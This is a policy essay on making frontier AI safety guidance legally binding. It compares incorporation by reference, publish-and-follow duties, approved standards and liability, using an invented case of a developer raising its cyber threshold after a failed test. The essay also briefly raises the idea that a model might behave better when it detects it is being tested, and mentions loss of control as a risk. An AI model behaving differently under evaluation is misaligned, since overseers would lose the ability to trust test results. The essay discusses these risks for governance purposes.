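There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and a company that disliked a British rule could withhold its model from British customers. If several large economies adopted the same principles, developers would find them much harder to avoid, and Britain would be less likely to write a law it soon had to change.

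But by the end of 2025, at least six companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. The EU passed its AI Act without waiting for a global agreement. Britain could negotiate principles while passing a short law that gave AISI the right to test any frontier model sold in the country. The law would not have to settle how much risk is acceptable, and the test results would give British negotiators better evidence about which principles they needed.

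### China's framework and its two kinds of standard

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a second a year later and version 3.0 in September 2026. Like the Berkeley profile, the framework is guidance. It sorts the risks of AI into categories and recommends measures against them.

The important difference is that TC260 also drafts national standards. It can use the framework to identify a risk, then write a standard for dealing with it. Under China's Standardization Law, a national standard is either recommended (prefixed GB/T) or mandatory (prefixed GB). Mandatory standards cover matters such as health, safety, national security and environmental protection, and a company may not sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet one.

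Companies can normally choose whether to follow a recommended standard, but a regulation can require them to comply with one, and officials can use one to judge whether a company has met a broader duty. China's Standardization Law also requires companies to disclose which standards they apply, and their products must meet the technical requirements of those standards. This is similar to California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, except that companies in China usually choose from standards somebody else has written.

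China applies both recommended and mandatory standards to generative AI. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In 2024, TC260 published a technical document on how to do the assessment, and a recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. Providers that want to complete their registration have a strong reason to follow it. GB 45438, which covers the labeling of AI-generated content, has been mandatory since September 2025.

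Both standards mainly concern training data, unlawful or harmful content, and labels. They do little about a model that escapes its developer's control or helps with a biological attack, which the framework has covered since its first version. China could move a recommendation on those dangers into a mandatory standard without a new statute or a vote by the companies that had to comply, so it could act faster than the United States could under a system like NERC's. Someone would still have to make the recommendation precise enough to test, which is no easier for Chinese officials than for American ones.

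## One recommendation drafted as a binding requirement in five ways

Turning guidance into law requires exact wording, and the legal route affects what that wording can achieve. The Berkeley profile recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance and not proceed when a model crosses one without adequate safeguards. This recommendation is a good test case because a developer has the strongest reason to avoid complying when a model is nearly ready to sell.

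### The recommendation and an invented case

In Map 1.5, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to "set policies on unacceptable-risk thresholds" and repeat NIST's advice to "cease in a safe manner" when catastrophic risks are present. Manage 1.1 applies the thresholds to each major decision to go ahead.

Under Manage 1.2, the profile also highlights NIST's advice to "regularly review risk tolerances and re-calibrate, as needed", using what the developer has learned from monitoring and assessment. Regular review is sensible, since a threshold from two years ago may be wrong. But the passage allows a developer to loosen its tolerances as well as tighten them, so it could escape a limit by relaxing it, even just after a model has failed a test.

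Suppose a developer's published framework forbids releasing any model that can take over more than 20% of a set of simulated company networks without human help, unless safeguards reliably block such attacks. In May, a new model takes over 30% of the networks, and its safeguards fail too often. On June 1, the company publishes a new framework with a threshold of 40%. It explains that the simulated networks have no active defenders and so exaggerate the danger. On June 3, it releases the model with the same safeguards.

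The explanation may be true. A good law would let a developer correct a bad test but not use the correction as an excuse to take more risk.

### Five drafts

The drafts below are illustrations and do not come from any real law. Each would rely on another section of the law to define severe harm and the developers covered.

> *Illustration of incorporation by reference.* A frontier developer must comply with Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, version 1.1 (January 2025), incorporated by reference. In those steps, "should" means "must".

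A real federal rule would need more detail. The rules in the eCFR require an agency to give the document's full title, author, publisher and identification number, and to say where people can examine a copy.

Whether the company broke this law is arguable. It had a threshold, and the model was below it on June 3. The regulator would have to prove that the release carried a "substantial probability" of severe harm, and the profile does not define "substantial probability". The regulator's best evidence would be the 20% threshold, which shows what the company considered unacceptable before it had a finished product at stake. The company would reply that the same profile encourages recalibration.

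> **Accepted means of compliance (illustration)**
>
> A frontier developer must be able to show the regulator that the risk of severe harm from each model it releases is acceptably low. Setting thresholds in advance and keeping to them, as the Berkeley profile recommends, is one accepted way to do this.

The company did not keep to the threshold it set before testing, so it probably cannot rely on the accepted method. It could still comply by showing in another way that the risk is low, for example with tests on networks with active defenders. If it never ran such tests, the regulator could reject its explanation without having to prove the model is dangerous. The weakness is the phrase "acceptably low", which the company and the regulator may interpret very differently.

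> *Illustrative publish-and-follow duty.* A frontier developer must publish its thresholds for severe harm and what it will do when a model crosses one, and must follow what it has published. It must publish any change and the reasons for it.

This draft resembles California's law, and the company has complied with it. Dated copies of the framework, the test results and the release date are enough to show this. If the company had released the model on May 31, before changing the framework, the same records would have proved a violation, even though the model and its safeguards were the same.

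> *Illustration: approved industry standard.* The AI standards body must propose thresholds for severe harm, a test for each, and the safeguards a model needs after crossing one. Once the regulator approves them, no frontier developer may release a model that crosses a threshold unless the model has those safeguards.

Here the company's own thresholds do not matter. If the approved threshold is 20%, the company broke the law on June 3, and either the regulator or the standards body can prove it with the test results and a check of the safeguards. If the approved threshold is 35%, the release was legal, although it would have violated the company's original framework.

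The company could ask the standards body for a higher threshold, but it would have to persuade other members and the regulator, which could take years. The delay would make it hard for one company to weaken the rule under commercial pressure. But if the simulated networks do exaggerate the danger, every developer would also have to keep using a flawed test until the next revision.

> *Illustration: evidence of due care.* In a lawsuit over severe harm from a frontier model, the court must consider whether the developer set thresholds in advance and kept to them, as recognized guidance recommends. Following or ignoring the guidance is evidence of whether the developer took due care, but does not decide the case.

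Nobody can sue on June 3, because nobody has suffered any harm. If criminals used the model in September to shut down a group of hospitals and patients died, the patients' families would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure caused the deaths.

Carelessness might be fairly easy to show. A court can order the company to hand over internal messages, and a jury would hear that the company doubled its threshold two days before the release. Causation would be harder to show, because the criminals acted deliberately and may have used several tools, and the company would argue that another model could have done the same job.

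A company cannot prove due care just by showing that its competitors did the same. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. The court held the tugs' owner responsible even though tug owners did not yet generally supply radios. A court could likewise find a developer careless even though it followed the industry's guidance, if that guidance was too weak.

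This route keeps up with technology because a court can consider the guidance available when the company released the model. But developers may not learn what the law required until people have died, and after a large enough disaster, the company may be unable to pay damages.

| Route | Did the company break the law? | Who can prove it | Main evidence | Who can update the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
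| Incorporation by reference | Arguable | Regulator | The old threshold, the failed safeguards and the probability of severe harm | The agency, by amending its rule |
| Accepted means of compliance | Yes, unless it can justify the release in another way | Regulator | The company's reasons and any further tests | The regulator, by accepting other guidance |
| Publish-and-follow duty | No | Regulator or attorney general, if there were a breach | Dated frameworks, test results and release date | The developer, for its own thresholds |
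| Approved industry standard | Yes, if the approved threshold is below 30% | Regulator or standards body | Results of the approved test and a check of the safeguards | The standards body, with the regulator's approval |
| Evidence of due care | No breach to prove until somebody suffers harm | The injured people or their families | Internal records and proof that the release caused the harm | Courts, as guidance and practice change |

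### Fixed editions and borrowed lawmakers

A law can cite an outside document by fixed reference, which adopts one edition, or by automatically updated reference, which also adopts the publisher's later revisions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires American federal agencies to use fixed references. So if the Berkeley group published a new edition that banned developers from loosening a threshold after a failed test, the company in the example could ignore that ban until the agency amended the rule.

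Congress could write a statute that refers to the latest version of a document, but the document's publisher could then change the law by revising it. The US Constitution restricts this. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the president approve "codes of fair competition" proposed by industry groups, because Congress had given almost no guidance on what the codes should contain. Five years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a system in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government agency made the decisions.

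The modern test is lenient, requiring only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever fills in the details. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications fund for which a private company prepares financial estimates, partly because the federal agency makes the final decision.

The draft for an approved industry standard would probably pass this test if Congress defined severe harm clearly and the regulator could reject a proposal. A statute that required developers to follow "the Berkeley profile, as amended" would be much riskier, because a few university researchers could change companies' legal duties without any official's approval. The publish-and-follow draft mostly avoids this problem because each developer is bound only by its own promises.

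State constitutions set their own limits, and some state courts have rejected automatic references to future editions of private codes. In the EU, the legislature can let the Commission supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law. There is a good argument that the amount of risk the public must bear is an essential part.

### Standards that people can read

People also need to be able to read the rules they must follow. The Berkeley profile is free online, so citing it would cause little difficulty. Access would become a problem if a body such as ISO turned the profile into a standard and charged for copies.

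American courts have recently favored public access to standards incorporated into law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a nonprofit could post such standards. The court found that the posting was fair use, an exception to copyright, because it was noncommercial and gave the public access to the law. ASTM, one of the organizations that sued, develops technical standards and funds the work by selling them.

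A second appeals court has gone further, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). UpCodes, a for-profit company, posts building codes and the standards they cite, and charges for extra features. The court refused to order it to remove ten ASTM standards because UpCodes was likely to show that posting them was fair use. The ruling is preliminary, and the court wanted more evidence about ASTM's lost sales.

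The court also found it reasonable to copy the "non-mandatory" portions, because they may help people understand what the law requires. That would matter for a document like the Berkeley profile, where a short instruction often comes with a page of explanation and examples.

The EU's highest court reached a similar result by a different argument. In March 2024, it ruled that harmonized standards for toy safety are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the Commission should have disclosed them on request (IPPT, *Toy safety standards part of EU law*, 2024). CEN and CENELEC replied that the judgment did not call their copyright into question (Euronews, 2024). People may therefore have a right to read a standard but not to republish it.

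In April 2026, the court ruled that certain standards built into EU laws must be available to the people those laws affect, even when intellectual-property rights protect the standards. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that the EU would be responsible for the costs.

Somebody has to pay for drafting standards. The Commission took the 2024 judgment to cover all harmonized standards, including those derived from international ones, and offered the standards bodies no compensation. Sweden's National Board of Trade, Kommerskollegium, warned that this reading threatened the finances of European standardization, and ISO and IEC sued. The worry about funding is reasonable, but it applies less to a standard written only for frontier developers. Few companies would need to buy such a standard, so sales could hardly cover the cost of drafting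 it, and governments could fund it for relatively little.

### How much risk, and how to measure it

The 20% threshold in the example combines two decisions. One is a value judgment about the highest probability of a disastrous cyberattack that the public should accept. The other is a measurement claim that a model scoring 20% on these simulated networks poses about that much risk. When the company raised the threshold to 40%, it said it was correcting the measurement. An outsider who sees only the two numbers cannot tell whether it was also accepting more danger.

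*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts, calls the choice of risk levels "an important political question" that governments have left to frontier AI companies. As an illustration, it suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Engineers can try to estimate a model's risk, but testing cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

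In other industries, public authorities usually make that decision. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to demonstrate that they meet the standard. The American benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the French one is ten times stricter. The two countries use broadly similar reactors, so the difference probably comes more from how much risk each will accept than from engineering.

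Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the American figure to the regulator. A legislature writing an AI law could define the harms, make the developer prove that its model is safe enough, forbid release when the proof is inadequate, and either set a maximum probability itself or name a public body to set one openly. None of these decisions depends on a particular test, so a statute can settle them for years.

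Another reason not to leave the limit to each company is that the public bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten companies each accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total chance would be about 1 in 100. Only a public authority can decide whether that total is acceptable and divide it among the companies.

The tests, the passing scores and the list of adequate safeguards have to stay revisable, because a test can become too easy for new models within months. Caputo and colleagues also point out that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or tools might reveal more. A low score therefore cannot prove that a model is harmless.

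Some risks are easier to express as probabilities than others. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are a promising case, because organizations already report incidents and small attacks will probably appear before disastrous ones. Loss of control is much harder to estimate. For such risks they suggest detailed scenarios, or capability thresholds where scenarios do not work either. A legal limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore be more meaningful for some risks than for others, and a regulator enforcing it would often have to judge the quality of an argument.

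Legislators usually decide what to prevent and experts decide how, but that division only partly works here. Using simulated networks without active defenders is a technical choice that also makes the test more cautious. Any change to the test can make the rule stricter or looser in practice, so a public authority needs to review technical changes that would allow a riskier model to pass.

### Principles first, rules later

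*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how specific a law should be. A rule prescribes particular behavior, such as driving no faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle describes the aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves drivers to work out what speed is reasonable. Most laws fall in between, and one law can be specific about some duties and general about others.

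They recommend asking how well people understand the risk and whether it is clear which behavior would reduce it. Lawmakers should write a specific rule only if the answers are good enough, and should then leave the detail to whoever has the expertise, can update the text quickly, and has incentives that match the public interest.

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices. They think the law can already be quite specific about what information developers must report, while security requirements should be moderately specific. They think a requirement to have thresholds and matching safeguards should stay fairly abstract for now, because attempts to set thresholds are new, tests for dangerous abilities lack established methods, and experts disagree about which safeguards are enough.

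They therefore recommend starting with a general duty, such as reducing risk "to an acceptable level", and making it more specific as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators would supervise developers closely, perhaps by stationing officials permanently in their offices, and urgently build their own expertise. The draft for accepted means of compliance comes closest to this plan.

Critics object that vague principles favor the regulated company, which interprets the principle first, knows the most about its model, and can release the model while the principle's meaning is still in dispute. Schuett and colleagues' own comparison supports much of this objection, listing gaps in accountability, possible under-compliance, harder verification and higher enforcement costs among the weaknesses of principles. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.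 In the invented case, a duty to keep risk "acceptable" would give the company a lot of room to dispute what the duty requires.

Their main answer is that judging a company's safety practices is easier than writing detailed rules for them. This is plausible, because an official who could not design a good cyber test can still notice that a company's explanation depends on active defenders and that the company never tested the model against any. Specific rules also have loopholes. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only during it. A model might likewise behave better when it detects a test.

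But the answer depends on a regulator with enough staff, access and willingness to say no. The EU's AI Office has some of these, while the United States has no regulator for frontier models. Without a capable regulator, a principle may be little better than voluntary guidance. Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

Part of the recommendation could be a specific rule now, even by their criteria. Nobody needs a mature science of AI testing to see why a company should not loosen a safety limit by itself just after a model has failed to meet it. A combined draft could keep the general principle and add that rule:

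> *Illustration: principle and rule combined.* A frontier developer must keep the risk of severe harm from its models below a level that the regulator sets and publishes. After testing a model, the developer may loosen a threshold for that model only if the regulator agrees that the original test overstated the risk.

Under this draft, the company broke the law on June 3, and the dated records prove it. If the company was right about the simulated networks, it could have shown the regulator its evidence and released the model later. The law should give the regulator a deadline to answer, perhaps 30 days, so a mistake in a test does not hold back a safe model indefinitely.

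A company could still avoid the requirement in the second sentence by setting its threshold at 60% before testing. To stop that, the regulator would have to enforce the first sentence by asking the company to explain why a model that takes over more than half of the networks poses an acceptable risk.
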